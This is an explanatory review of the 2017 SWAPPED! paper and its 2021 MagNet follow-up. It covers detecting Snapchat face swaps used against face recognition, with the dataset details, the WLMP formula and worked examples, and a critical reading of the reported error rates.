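# The SWAPPED! paper (2017): detecting face swaps made with Snapchat

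## What was the SWAPPED! paper, and what did its dataset show?

*SWAPPED! Digital Face Presentation Attack Detection via Weighted Local Magnitude Pattern* is a seven-page conference paper on how to detect face swaps, meaning images or videos in which one person's face replaces another's. Akshay Agarwal, Richa Singh, Mayank Vatsa and Afzel Noore presented it at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics in Denver, held from 1 to 4 October 2017. The US National Science Foundation sponsored the work. The title page of another paper the four wrote that year, *Face Presentation Attack with Latex Masks in Multispectral Videos*, lists Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa at IIIT-Delhi and Noore at West Virginia University. The same four also wrote the 2021 follow-up to *SWAPPED!*.

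In the 2017 abstract, the authors claimed two contributions, a dataset and a detector. The dataset, called the SWAPPED database, contains genuine face videos and videos they altered with the face-swapping function of Snapchat, a messaging app. The detector is built on a hand-designed texture feature, the Weighted Local Magnitude Pattern (WLMP). They also ran the swapped videos through a commercial face recognition system, and in over 90% of cases its best match was the person whose face they had swapped in.

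The abstract gives no counts of people or videos. The counts below come from the follow-up paper, *MagNet* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which extended the detector and described a Snapchat dataset in full. This is probably the 2017 dataset, for reasons given with the counts.

### The threat

A face recognition system reduces a face image to a numerical description and compares it with descriptions of images it already holds. The stored images are called the enrolled images, or the gallery, and the new image is called the probe. Systems use this comparison for verification or identification. In verification, someone claims to be a particular person, such as the owner of a phone or the holder of a passport. The system compares the probe with that person's enrolled image and accepts the claim if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. In identification, there is no claim to check,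 so the system compares the probe with everyone in the gallery and ranks them by similarity. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of probes for which the expected person ranks first.

A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead such a system through what the attacker shows it. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a test of 82 detection algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, follows the international standard ISO/IEC 30107 in defining it as presenting an object, or one's own features, to the capture device in order to interfere with the system's policy. The attacker may want to pass as someone else, for instance to get into a bank account, or may only want to avoid being recognised, perhaps by a casino that has banned them.

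Most research before 2017 concerned physical attacks. In *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (2020), Singh, Agarwal and colleagues trace the public datasets from printed photographs in 2010, through more prints and replayed videos in 2011 and 2012, to 130 videos of real faces and silicone masks in 2017. Photographs and videos dominated because people's faces are all over social media and good cameras, printers and screens are cheap (*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, 2021). The four SWAPPED! authors had also worked on physical attacks, and their latex-mask paper came with 1,350 videos.

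Agarwal and colleagues thought Snapchat changed who could attack a face recognition system. A convincing mask takes money and some craft, and altering a face convincingly on a computer used to take skill too. In the earliest demonstration they cite, from 2014, researchers blended pairs of faces in an image editor and kept the results that scored best against a recognition system. A phone app can alter a face convincingly in a few taps, so the 2017 abstract warns that "anyone can digitally attack" such a system. In 2021, they added that banks were letting customers log in by face from home, where no staff are watching.

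Whether a Snapchat video counts as a presentation attack depends on how it reaches the system and which definition is used. If someone plays it on a tablet in front of a camera, it is one, and *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) treats a deepfake shown this way as a kind of replay attack. If someone bypasses the camera and feeds the file straight into the software, Ngan and colleagues call it an injection attack, and they left such attacks out of their test. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues used a much looser definition that included anything that can affect the system's decision. They divided attacks into physical and digital, so an altered image is a "digital presentation attack" whichever route it takes. The same group had used the term differently in 2020, when an overview by Singh and colleagues listed presentation attacks under physical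 attacks and put the Snapchat work in a separate chapter on digital attacks.

When a camera films a print or a screen, the resulting video shows lost texture, extra noise and the rippling interference known as a Moiré pattern. Detectors for photo and replay attacks can use those traces. A swapped video that goes into the software as a file has none of them, so the only evidence of tampering is whatever the swap itself left in the face. Although the disagreement is partly about terminology, this technical difference is a good reason to want a separate dataset.

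### How to score a detector

A detector gives each image or video a score, higher for more suspicious, and flags everything that reaches some threshold $T$. It can go wrong in two directions, and the biometrics standards have a name for each. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that it accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it flags as attacks, "bona fide" being the field's term for an unaltered face. If the genuine samples score $b_1,\dots,b_N$ and the attacks score $p_1,\dots,p_P$, then

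$$\text{BPCER}(T)=\frac{\text{number of } b_i \ge T}{N},\qquad \text{APCER}(T)=\frac{\text{number of } p_j < T}{P}.$$

Suppose we test a detector on 100 genuine videos and 200 swapped ones. At some threshold, it flags 30 of the genuine videos, a BPCER of 30%, and misses 20 of the swapped ones, an APCER of 10%. The average of the two rates, called ACER, is 20%. If we raise the threshold, the detector needs more evidence to flag a video, so it might flag only 18 genuine videos but miss 36 swapped ones. Both rates are then 18%, which is the equal error rate (EER). Lower is better for all four measures.

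The EER is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of threshold, but a detector can be run at a different threshold in practice. Ngan and colleagues contrast automatic border gates, where a false alarm every few travellers would be intolerable, with access to bank accounts, where missing an attack is worse than annoying a customer. The ACER can also hide a large difference between the two error rates it averages, because 10% and 30% give the same ACER as 20% and 20%.

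Agarwal and colleagues report all four rates. They set the threshold at the equal-error point of a separate development set, then apply it to the test videos, where APCER and BPCER can therefore differ noticeably.

### How Snapchat makes the swap

The user gives the app a host video or image and a picture of the donor, the person whose face will be put into the host. Agarwal and colleagues describe the steps that follow as fairly classical computer graphics.

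The software first finds the face in each image, for which the authors name the Viola-Jones detector, a fast but old method. It then finds landmarks, the points that mark the eyes, the mouth and the edge of the face, with an Active Shape Model, a statistical description of how such points are usually arranged. It fits a three-dimensional mesh to these landmarks, and the mesh follows the head in real time as it turns and as the expression changes. With landmarks on both faces, the software can transfer the central region of the donor's face onto the host's and then blend the boundary so that no seam shows.

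(For the detector and the shape model the authors cite the academic papers that introduced them, so this may be an informed reconstruction of Snapchat's software more than an inside account. They also call the results "morphed" about as often as "swapped". In most of the literature a morph is a blend of two faces that resembles both people, which is a different thing.)

The finished video combines the donor's eyes, nose and mouth with the host's hair, head outline, background and movement. In an impersonation, the attacker would be the host and the victim would be the donor. The attacker would need only a decent frontal photograph of the victim.

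According to the SWAPPED! paper, Snapchat swaps faces by taking pixels from a photograph, warping them into place and smoothing the join. This runs on a phone and needs no training on the two people. A deepfake, by contrast, uses a neural network that has learned to produce a particular person's face. For the videos in *DeepFakes* (2018), a study of whether such fakes threaten face recognition, the researchers chose pairs of people and trained a network for each pair, which then generated the new face. The two processes may well leave different traces, so a detector that catches one kind of fake won't necessarily catch the other.

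### What is in the dataset

The genuine half of the Snapchat set consists of 129 videos of 110 people. Agarwal and colleagues recorded them over two months with the front cameras of mobile phones, outdoors, in hallways and inside offices, without controlling the light or the background. Each video lasts about six seconds. Together they contain more than 30,000 frames with a detected face, or roughly 230 per video.

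For the swapped half of the dataset, the authors took two good frontal photographs of each of 84 donors, under somewhat more controlled conditions. None of the donors is among the 110 people in the genuine videos. The authors then used Snapchat to put the donors' faces into videos of 31 hosts. This produced 612 swapped videos, about 20 per host and seven per donor, or just under a quarter of the 2,604 possible host-donor pairs.

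The researchers cropped each face in both halves of the dataset and scaled it to 296 × 296 pixels. Cropping removes most of the background, so a detector has little besides the face to work on.

The dataset has nearly five swapped videos for every genuine one, but the 612 swapped videos are much less varied than that number suggests. They show the heads and surroundings of just 31 people, with different faces pasted in. The set is a reasonable sample of what Snapchat's swap does to a face, but it includes few people, and all the swaps were made with one app.

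The Snapchat videos described in a 2021 paper are probably the 2017 SWAPPED! videos, but this is an inference, because the 2021 paper presented them as its own new subset of a larger database called IDAgender. The other two subsets came from morphthing.com, a face-blending website, and FaceApp, an app that changes a face's apparent age or gender. The rank-1 result with a commercial system is nearly the same in both papers, over 90% in the 2017 abstract and about 90% in 2021, although two separate sets of Snapchat videos could easily have produced that. The stronger evidence is that a 2020 overview by Singh and colleagues gives the 2017 database 129 subjects, exactly the number of genuine videos in the 2021 description. The 2021 paper reports 110 people, but the overview's figure of 129 "unique subjects" most likely comes from counting one person per video. Despite this small discrepancy,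 the 2021 figures are probably the right ones to use for the SWAPPED database.

### The face recognition test

To assess the security risk, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the swaps could fool FaceVACS, a commercial face recognition product. They collected more frontal photographs of the donors and enrolled them as the gallery. As probes, they used 30 random frames from each swapped video, for a total of 18,360 if every video supplied all 30. The top match was the donor about 90% of the time. The 2017 abstract gives "over 90%" for the same kind of test but does not name the system.

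FaceVACS's accuracy here is how often it identified the person whose face the authors had pasted in, rather than the person in front of the camera, so a high figure is bad news.

The result is good evidence that Snapchat's swap carries identity across along with the general look of a face. The host's hair, head shape and surroundings remained in the video, and the blending had softened the join, yet enough of the donor survived for a commercial system to pick that donor out. The design has a real strength as well: since the gallery photographs were new ones, FaceVACS could not succeed just by recognising the very picture that had gone into the app. If all 84 donors were in the gallery, guessing would have been right a little over 1% of the time. (The 18,360 frames are a less impressive sample than they look, because 30 frames from one short video are close to being 30 copies of the same evidence.)

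The rank-1 result is weaker evidence that a swap would get someone past a face-recognition lock. Identification of this kind always produces a best match, however poor, so the donor only had to look more like the swapped face than dozens of other people did. The gallery, as described in the paper, contained only donors, so the test doesn't show whether FaceVACS would have scored a swapped face as more similar to the donor than to the host. A gallery of a million people would have contained many more lookalikes, and the rank-1 figure would probably have been lower.

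Verification instead compares the swapped face with one enrolled image, and the score has to exceed a threshold that the operator sets so that strangers are rarely accepted. A 2019 competition on recognising disguised faces, summarised by Singh and colleagues, shows how much the threshold matters. The leading entries did well when the organisers allowed some false acceptances. When the organisers allowed none, which is closer to what a highly secure building would want, the systems accepted fewer than 10% of the true matches. If genuine photographs of a person can fail that often, a face that is only partly theirs could easily fail too.

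The 2021 paper shows that a face can rank first and still have a low similarity score. Agarwal and colleagues also ran FaceVACS on their FaceApp images, in which the app had changed people's apparent age or gender. Rank-1 accuracy fell by only two or three percentage points, from above 99%. But the similarity scores they quote dropped from 0.999 for unaltered images to 0.187 after a change of age and 0.397 after a change of gender, and they interpret scores that low as successfully evading recognition. For the Snapchat videos, they report only the ranks. It would help to know the share of swapped videos that FaceVACS accepts as the donor at a threshold that rejects, say, all but one stranger in a thousand.

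The closest thing to such a check is Agarwal and colleagues' claim that an iPhone unlocked every time they played a swapped video of its enrolled owner to its camera. They do not give the number of trials.

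## How does the detector tell a swapped face from a genuine one?

The detector measures how much neighbouring pixels in a face differ in brightness. Software that alters a face usually smooths and blends the result to hide mismatches between the two source images, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike. Agarwal and colleagues therefore hypothesised that magnifying small differences between pixels would reveal a swap even when it looks seamless to a person.

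The abstract of *SWAPPED! Digital face presentation attack detection via weighted local magnitude pattern* names the feature (WLMP) but gives no formula, so the details below come from a 2021 paper by the same researchers. The 2017 method was probably the same. *Evading Face Recognition via Partial Tampering of Faces* (Majumdar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2017 detector as WLMP followed by a support vector machine (SVM), which is also the basic detector in the 2021 paper. The 2021 paper also gives the same error rate for plain WLMP as for the 2017 method.

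### Why smoothing leaves a trace

In a greyscale image, each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose five pixels in a row have the values 100, 106, 97, 106 and 100 because of ordinary skin texture and camera noise. If we replace each of the middle three with the average of itself and its two neighbours, they become 101, 103 and 101. The differences between them shrink from 9 to 2, and nobody would notice the change by eye.

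Snapchat's blending does something like this along the join. Warping the donor's photograph to fit the host's head probably does it over the rest of the swapped region, because most of the warped pixels fall between the original ones, and software usually fills them in by averaging the original pixels nearby.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers gives the idea some support. Majumdar and colleagues replaced or blended the eyes, nose or mouth in photographs with those of another person, and smoothed the edges of the replaced parts. They then trained a neural network to detect the altered photographs, using the ordinary image and a high-pass filtered copy, which keeps only rapid changes between nearby pixels. The network was right 82% of the time with the filtered copy alone, 88% with the ordinary image alone and 91% with both. They trained on equal numbers of original and altered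 images, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Fine local differences evidently carry a lot of information about tampering, but a detector that uses only those differences is less accurate.

In the 2021 paper, Agarwal and colleagues also expect small artefacts around the eyes and mouth, where the software forces one person's features into another's face. *Panoptic defenses for secure computer vision*, Agarwal's 2020 doctoral thesis, likewise describes the feature as a way to highlight "irregularities". But artefacts make a patch of skin less regular, while smoothing makes it too regular, so the two should change the pixel differences in opposite directions. An SVM can handle either, since it learns from examples which way the differences go. The distinction matters for the formula, which is much better suited to finding smoothness than artefacts.

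### The calculation

WLMP works on patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Call the brightness of the central pixel $g_c$ and those of its eight neighbours $g_0,\dots,g_7$. The first step is to compute the eight absolute differences $|g_i-g_c|$, ignoring whether each neighbour is brighter or darker. The next is to sort them from smallest to largest, giving $d_{(0)}\le d_{(1)}\le\dots\le d_{(7)}$. The smallest is then multiplied by 1, the next by 2, the next by 4 and so on up to 128, and the results are added. Any total above 255 becomes 255:

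$$\text{WLMP}=\min\left(255,\ \sum_{p=0}^{7}2^{p}\,d_{(p)}\right).$$

Take a central pixel of 100 with neighbours 101, 98, 103, 100, 97, 105, 99 and 110. The sorted differences are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 10. The weighted sum is

$$0+2+4+16+48+96+320+1280=1766,$$

so the patch gets the value 255.

The same powers of two appear in the local binary pattern (LBP), an older texture feature that WLMP modifies. LBP keeps the neighbours in a fixed order around the centre and records only a 1 for each neighbour at least as bright as the centre and a 0 for each darker one:

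$$\text{LBP}=\sum_{p=0}^{7}2^{p}\,s(g_p-g_c),\qquad s(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{if } x<0.\end{cases}$$

With the neighbours in the order given above, the example patch produces 1 + 4 + 8 + 32 + 128 = 173. LBP treats the neighbour at 110 exactly like the one at 101, which is a serious drawback if the evidence lies in how large the differences are. Here is how the two features treat four patches, all with a central pixel of 100:

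| Patch | Neighbours | LBP | WLMP before the cap | WLMP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Textured | 101, 98, 103, 100, 97, 105, 99, 110 | 173 | 1,766 | 255 |
| Same patch, smoothed | 101, 99, 101, 100, 99, 101, 99, 101 | 173 | 254 | 254 |
| Nearly flat | six of 100, two of 101 | 255 | 192 | 192 |
| Sharp edge | five of 100, three of 180 | 255 | 17,920 | 255 |

Smoothing the first patch doesn't change its LBP value, and LBP can't distinguish the nearly flat patch from the sharp edge. Before the cap, WLMP separates all four patches by a wide margin. But its sorting discards information about direction, so a patch has the same WLMP value however we rotate it or shuffle its neighbours, whereas LBP records which side of the patch is brighter.

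### From patches to a verdict

The WLMP values of all the patches in a face go into a histogram, a count of how many patches have each value from 0 to 255. This gives 256 numbers per face, however the patches are arranged. (Agarwal and colleagues write that they "tessellate" the image. Laid side by side, 98 × 98 patches fit into one of their 296 × 296 face crops. If the patches overlap, as they usually do for LBP, there are about nine times as many.)

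A histogram like this doesn't record where in the face a value occurred. The SWAPPED! paper shows images of WLMP values in which, according to the paper, the altered regions around the eyes, nose and mouth stand out, but in the histogram a smooth patch on the forehead counts the same as one beside the nose. The detector has to work from the overall mix of smooth and textured patches, and it doesn't search for a seam.

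The SVM treats each histogram as a point in a space with 256 dimensions. During training, it uses histograms from faces labelled genuine or swapped to find a boundary between the two groups with the widest possible gap on either side. It then scores a new face by which side of the boundary its histogram falls on and how far away it is.

Agarwal and colleagues score a video by averaging the scores of all its frames. If three frames have suspicion scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the first frame would pass as genuine on its own, but the video averages 0.6 and is flagged. Averaging helps with errors that affect only some frames, such as those blurred by a sudden movement, but not with a genuine video that looks suspiciously smooth throughout.

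### What the cap throws away

The cap at 255 gives the same value, 255, to every patch in which any neighbour differs from the centre by 2 or more. The largest difference in a patch gets a weight of 128, so in these patches it alone contributes at least 256. The other patches contain only differences of 0 and 1. Their value is 0 with no differences of 1, 128 with one, 128 + 64 = 192 with two, and so on.

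For whole-number pixels, the published formula can produce only nine values: 0, 128, 192, 224, 240, 248, 252, 254 and 255. The other 247 histogram bins are always empty. This follows from the formula, but Agarwal and colleagues do not discuss it.

On this reading, the histogram mostly measures how much of the face is almost perfectly flat, with no pixel more than one brightness level away from the centre of its patch. That is a reasonable but blunt test of the idea that swaps are too smooth. In the table, smoothing reduced the first patch from 1,766 to 254 before the cap, but only from 255 to 254 after it. The histogram is poor at detecting artefacts, because slightly uneven skin and an obvious seam both come out as 255.

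The code used for SWAPPED! may scale the pixels differently. Image software often divides brightness by 255, so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The largest possible WLMP sum would then be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255, and the histogram could use its whole range. But the cap would then never be needed. Because SWAPPED! describes a cap, the code probably used whole-number pixel values, though only checking the code could settle it.

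If the feature measures flatness, anything else that flattens a face will also affect it, including video compression, a phone camera's noise reduction, and enlarging a small face to 296 × 296 pixels. This is a particular worry with the Snapchat dataset, because the genuine videos came from phone cameras and the swapped ones came from the app. If the genuine videos never passed through Snapchat, an SVM could do fairly well by learning to recognize the app's video processing rather than the face swap. A good control would be to record genuine faces in Snapchat with the swap turned off and count how many the detector flags.

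Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Snapchat's smoothing makes its swaps harder to detect than the output of morphthing.com or FaceApp. This seems to conflict with the hypothesis that the detector identifies swaps by their smoothing. Both could be true if smoothing removes obvious artefacts but leaves a subtler trace, in which case more smoothing would not always make a swap easier to detect.

### Which neighbour gets the most weight?

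In the 2021 paper, Agarwal and colleagues write that they sort and multiply to give more weight to the pixel most similar to the centre, but their procedure gives that pixel the least weight. In ascending order, the most similar pixel comes first and gets a weight of 1, and the least similar comes last and gets 128.

The mistake is probably in the explanation, not the procedure. SWAPPED! later reports a test of descending order, described as the reverse of WLMP and as giving more weight to the "least discriminant neighbor". That neighbour is presumably the one that differs least from the centre, so ordinary WLMP must favour the one that differs most. Agarwal is less explicit in the thesis, where the weight of each difference is "based on its magnitude", but this also fits better with larger differences getting larger weights.

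This discrepancy matters because the two orders give very different values. In descending order, the textured patch in the table would get 184, its smoothed version 127 and the nearly flat patch 3. Only the sharp edge would reach the cap. Descending order did clearly worse on the Snapchat videos in the authors' tests, although it looks like the better feature because it uses far more of the histogram and still responds to smoothing. Either the nearly flat patches are unusually informative, or the code differs from the published formula in some way that matters, such as the scaling of the pixels. Anyone rebuilding the detector should try both orders.

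### How MagNet extends the feature

MagNet, the 2021 detector, runs WLMP on both the original face and filtered versions of it, then combines the results. A filter is a 3 × 3 grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the software multiplies each of the nine pixels by its weight and adds the results to get one new pixel. With suitable weights, the output is large at edges and near zero on flat skin, so a filter can bring out faint traces around the eyes and mouth before WLMP measures them.

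Agarwal and colleagues took their filters from GoogLeNet, a neural network already trained to classify photographs. They chose its second layer because early layers tend to respond to simple things such as edges. They describe four filters in that layer, each measuring 3 × 3 × 64, and average each over its 64 slices to get a 3 × 3 grid. They call the result non-linear WLMP (NL-WLMP) because of how the network learned the weights, although applying such a grid is a linear operation.

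The averaging is rather crude. Inside a network, each of the 64 slices would act on a different output of the previous layer, and averaging them can cancel positive weights against negative ones. The four resulting grids come from GoogLeNet, but they don't do what the original filters did.

It is also somewhat unclear how the filters are applied. SWAPPED! describes plain WLMP as the special case where the filter is all ones, and says this leaves the patch unchanged. That is true if the software only multiplies each pixel by its own weight. But the paper calls the operation a convolution, and an ordinary convolution with a filter of ones would add the nine pixels together and blur the image.

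In either case, filtered pixels are generally not whole numbers, so the nine-value limit no longer applies and the histogram can hold more information. The choice of filter also seems to matter to NL-WLMP's better results. SWAPPED! reports that filters learned from 50,000 patches of natural images without a neural network barely improved on plain WLMP, although they should have removed the limit just as well.

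NL-WLMP has its own SVM. Each of the two SVMs gives a face one score for being genuine, $y_r$, and another for being an attack, $y_p$, and MagNet takes a weighted sum:

$$\text{final score}=w_1\begin{bmatrix}y_{r1}\\ y_{p1}\end{bmatrix}+w_2\begin{bmatrix}y_{r2}\\ y_{p2}\end{bmatrix}.$$

If the plain detector gives an attack score of 0.3 with a weight of 0.4, and the filtered one gives 0.7 with a weight of 0.6, the combined attack score is 0.54. Agarwal and colleagues choose the weights by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They repeat the search for each database, using its training and development data, so the weights can differ from one kind of fake to another.

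## How accurate was the detector, and did it work on other fakes?

The 2017 detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 18.2% on Snapchat videos, meaning that at the threshold where its two error rates match, it misses nearly one in five swapped videos and flags nearly one in five genuine ones. This figure comes from the 2021 paper, in which Agarwal and colleagues list their 2017 method in the results. *SWAPPED! Digital face presentation attack detection via weighted local magnitude pattern* gives no error rates in its abstract and claims there only to outperform several existing approaches.

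The 2021 paper also covers many other kinds of fake, some with error rates at or near zero. Those results are all for MagNet, the successor to the 2017 detector. No similar results are reported for the 2017 detector itself.

### The protocol

Agarwal and colleagues split the 129 genuine videos into three groups, or folds, of 40, 40 and 49. They split the 612 swapped videos into ten folds by host, with three hosts in each of the first nine folds and four in the last. In each run, they trained the detector on one genuine fold and one swapped fold, then tested it on the remaining videos. The published figures are averages over all 30 (3 × 10) possible pairs of training folds.

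The authors trained on a small share of their videos to see how detectors cope with few examples, whereas researchers usually train on most of their data. On average, a run had 43 genuine and 61 swapped videos for training, and 86 genuine and 551 swapped ones for testing. Half of the training set also served as the development set, which is used to set the threshold. If the SVM was trained only on the other half, it had about 20 genuine videos and 30 swapped ones, with only one or two hosts among them. More training data might well have lowered all the error rates.

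### Results on the Snapchat videos

The table compares the 2017 method with MagNet and four of the older texture features that the authors tested. All figures are percentages. The last two columns use the threshold from the development set.

| Detector | EER, videos | EER, frames | Swapped videos missed (APCER) | Genuine videos flagged (BPCER) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LBP | 21.7 | 27.1 | 16.51 | 26.28 |
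| LPQ | 22.9 | 28.7 | 33.33 | 14.58 |
| BSIF | 25.2 | 30.2 | 29.96 | 20.07 |
| Haralick + RDWT | 25.6 | 28.9 | 13.99 | 35.24 |
| 2017 method (WLMP) | 18.2 | 24.5 | 6.71 | 29.51 |
| MagNet | 13.2 | 18.0 | 5.62 | 20.15 |

Every detector did better on whole videos than on single frames, as we would expect from averaging the scores. Haralick + RDWT, which combines texture statistics with a wavelet transform, had the highest per-video EER, although it had done well on physical attacks such as prints and replays. This supports the paper's case for a separate dataset of digital fakes, since a detector that works well on photographed screens can still do poorly on swaps.

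The 2017 method had an average error of 18.1%, but it made far more errors on genuine videos than on swapped ones. It missed 6.71% of the swapped videos and flagged 29.51% of the genuine ones, which in a typical run means about 37 missed swaps out of 551 and 25 false alarms out of 86. That false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a bank. If 1,000 people logged in and ten of them were attackers using Snapchat, the detector would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 292 honest customers, so roughly 97% of its alarms would be false.

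The imbalance probably arose because the threshold came from very few genuine videos. A set of 20 or 40 can't cover the wide variety of settings, so many of the genuine test videos would differ from those used to set the threshold. The swapped videos all came from one app and may resemble each other more. This explanation is an inference, but most of the other detectors erred in the same direction. A different threshold would give fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. At the EER, where the two error rates are equal, each is about 18%.

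### Did it really beat the older features?

Per video, the 2017 method's EER was 3.5 percentage points lower than LBP's. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either method's EER across runs, which was 5.6 points for the 2017 method and 6.1 for LBP.

The lead could still be real, because an average over 30 runs is much steadier than a single run. If the runs were independent, the lead would be about 2.3 times its standard error, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. But they aren't independent, because there are only three genuine folds, so each group of ten runs trains on the same genuine videos, and the test sets also overlap heavily. A count of how often the 2017 method beat LBP when both had the same training and test videos would help, but Agarwal and colleagues give only averages.

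SWAPPED! uses McNemar's significance test, which looks at the cases where one classifier is right and the other is wrong. The test compares WLMP with its own filtered and combined versions, but not with LBP. WLMP is probably somewhat better than LBP on these videos, since it also leads by 2.6 points on frames, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The order of sorting made a bigger difference than the choice between WLMP and LBP. SWAPPED! reports that sorting the pixel differences in descending order, so that the smallest difference got the largest weight, raised the EER from 18.2% to 25.5% per video and from 24.5% to 29.3% per frame. This reversed feature was worse than LBP on both measures. WLMP's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the weights.

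### How much did MagNet improve on it?

MagNet, which combines plain WLMP with WLMP on filtered images, reduced the EER to 13.2% per video and 18.0% per frame. Most of the practical benefit came from fewer false alarms. MagNet flagged 20.15% of genuine videos, down from 29.51%, while the share of missed swaps fell by only about one percentage point.

Agarwal and colleagues describe MagNet as a 34% improvement in per-video EER over the second-best feature, which they name as LBP. In their own table, the second-best feature is the 2017 method, and MagNet's EER is 27% lower than that. (The 34% matches the per-frame comparison with LBP. Per video, the improvement over LBP is 39%.)

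The improvement may come more from combining two versions of WLMP than from the neural network's filters. SWAPPED! also reports results for plain WLMP combined with a version whose filters were learned from natural images without a neural network. That version alone had a per-video EER of 17.6%, hardly better than plain WLMP, but the combination had 14.3%. So most of the per-video improvement from 18.2% to 13.2% was possible without a neural network. The neural filters mattered more on frames, where the combination that used them had an EER of 18.0%, against 21.0% for the other combination.

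The standard deviation of MagNet's frame EER looks oddly low at 0.4 points, compared with 5.1 for plain WLMP on frames and 3.4 for MagNet on videos. Combining two detectors can reduce the variation, but a tenfold reduction would be surprising, and SWAPPED! doesn't comment on it. The figure could be a misprint or the result of a different calculation.

The paper compares MagNet with neural networks on frames only. Two of the networks, S-MIL (a deepfake detector, 16.9%) and VGG-16 (a general image classifier, 17.7%), had a slightly lower EER than MagNet (18.0%). MagNet had a slightly lower average of the two error rates at the chosen threshold (ACER), with 17.6% against 18.2% and 18.4%. These differences are too small to rank the three. XceptionNet, at 19.7%, was slightly worse than MagNet and much better than the 2017 method, at 24.5%.

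The small training folds probably hurt the neural networks' results, since these networks usually need far more examples than an SVM with 256 inputs. MagNet is clearly faster. It took 0.2 seconds per image on an ordinary workstation without a graphics processor, compared with 3 seconds for a neural network.

### Why were the Snapchat swaps the hardest?

SWAPPED! also trained and tested MagNet separately on images from morphthing.com and FaceApp. Its frame EER was 0.0% for morphthing.com and 0.4% for FaceApp, far below the 18.0% for Snapchat.

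Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Snapchat's smoothing. They say that morphthing.com does not smooth its swaps, and that FaceApp changes a face so drastically that the alteration is easier to detect. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have done so by smoothing the morphthing.com images and running the detector again.

Alternatively, the other two sets may be easy for reasons that have little to do with the faces. Plain LBP had an EER of only 0.6% on the morphthing.com images and 1.3% on the FaceApp images. A website or an app is likely to save its output with its own image size and compression, and a texture feature could pick that up without detecting that the face was altered. The paper gives too little detail about the files to tell whether this happened.

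### Tests on other fakes

In the most informative test of whether MagNet generalises, Agarwal and colleagues trained MagNet and VGG-16 on Snapchat videos and tested them on FaceApp images. MagNet had an EER of 12.0%, while VGG-16 had 46.1%, close to guessing. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.94 for MagNet and 0.56 for VGG-16. AUC is the chance that a random altered face gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. VGG-16 had been marginally better than MagNet on Snapchat videos, so it had evidently learned features specific to them, while what MagNet learned also applies to FaceApp images.

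The detector could still be picking up a side effect of passing an image through an app, which the Snapchat and FaceApp fakes have in common. Judging the detector by its EER and AUC also assumes that we can choose a new threshold for the new kind of fake. Someone who kept the Snapchat threshold might see much worse results on FaceApp images.

The Snapchat-trained MagNet also caught all 640 deepfake videos from *DeepFakes*, an APCER of 0.0%. *SWAPPED!* calls this perfect detection but gives no BPCER. A detector that flags every face would also have an APCER of 0.0%, so the result doesn't show that MagNet can separate these deepfakes from genuine videos. This matters in practice because MagNet flagged about a fifth of the genuine videos in its own dataset.

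Genuine videos, the missing half of the test, were available. The creators of the deepfakes had made them from a public set with ten genuine videos for each of the 32 people involved. They had used both the genuine and fake videos to test a detector based on image quality, which had an EER of 3.33% on the low-quality fakes and 8.97% on the high-quality ones. The deepfake software produced faces of only 64 × 64 or 128 × 128 pixels, and enlarging those to MagNet's 296 × 296 would make them very smooth. If the genuine faces were also small, enlarging them would smooth them too, and MagNet might classify them as fake.

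In all but one of the remaining tests, the authors trained MagNet on the same kind of fake they tested it on. The best known of these tests used the dataset from *FaceForensics* (2018), in which the Face2Face software transfers one person's expressions to another person's face. The target keeps their identity, so these are not face swaps. MagNet classified all the test videos correctly, and the authors compared this 100% accuracy with 96.80% to 99.96% for twelve other methods.

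This comparison is unfair to the other methods. Their accuracies are for single frames, as the descriptions in *FaceForensics* and the other source of the figures, *Detecting Face2Face Facial Reenactment in Videos* (Kumar, Vatsa and Singh, 2020), show. MagNet's 100% is for whole videos. On frames, MagNet's ACER was 1.00%, or a balanced accuracy of 99.00%, which would be higher than the accuracy of three of the twelve methods and lower than that of the other nine.

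The figures for the other methods also come from uncompressed video, and the paper gives no results for MagNet on compressed versions. In the *FaceForensics* tests, a hand-designed detector that, like WLMP, relied on fine differences between pixels fell from 99.40% to 58.16% accuracy under strong compression, while XceptionNet fell from 99.93% to 87.81%. WLMP's accuracy might fall in a similar way, because compression removes much of the fine texture that it measures.

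MagNet's EER on deepfakes from YouTube was 2.05%, against 6.89% for a neural network. Agarwal and colleagues collected 2,388 faces of each class (elsewhere they give a total of 2,338), divided them at random into five folds, and trained on four folds at a time. They don't mention keeping frames from the same video in the same fold. If they didn't, the test set would contain near-copies of training images, and a detector could do well by recognising the video. Their footnote for the source links to a single YouTube video, which may be only an example. If most of the faces came from it, the problem would be severe.

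Later researchers are more careful about this. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, keeps each genuine video and all the fakes made from it in the same split, and uses at most ten frames per video for each kind of forgery.

The exception is a test with generative adversarial networks (GANs), neural networks trained to produce realistic images. Jain and colleagues had used two GANs to change attributes such as hair, age and gender in images of faces, and the MagNet paper tested its detector on the results. With training and test images from the same GAN, MagNet was right at least 99.88% of the time. When MagNet was trained on images from one GAN and tested on images from the other, accuracy fell to 95.32%, with 6.90% of the fakes missed and 2.27% of the genuine images flagged. This is better evidence than the deepfake test because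 it includes both error rates, but again it doesn't involve face swaps.

### What else could the detector have learned?

The detector may have learned traces of Snapchat's video processing instead of signs of the swap. Changing the threshold would not fix this, and Agarwal and colleagues describe no control that would rule it out.

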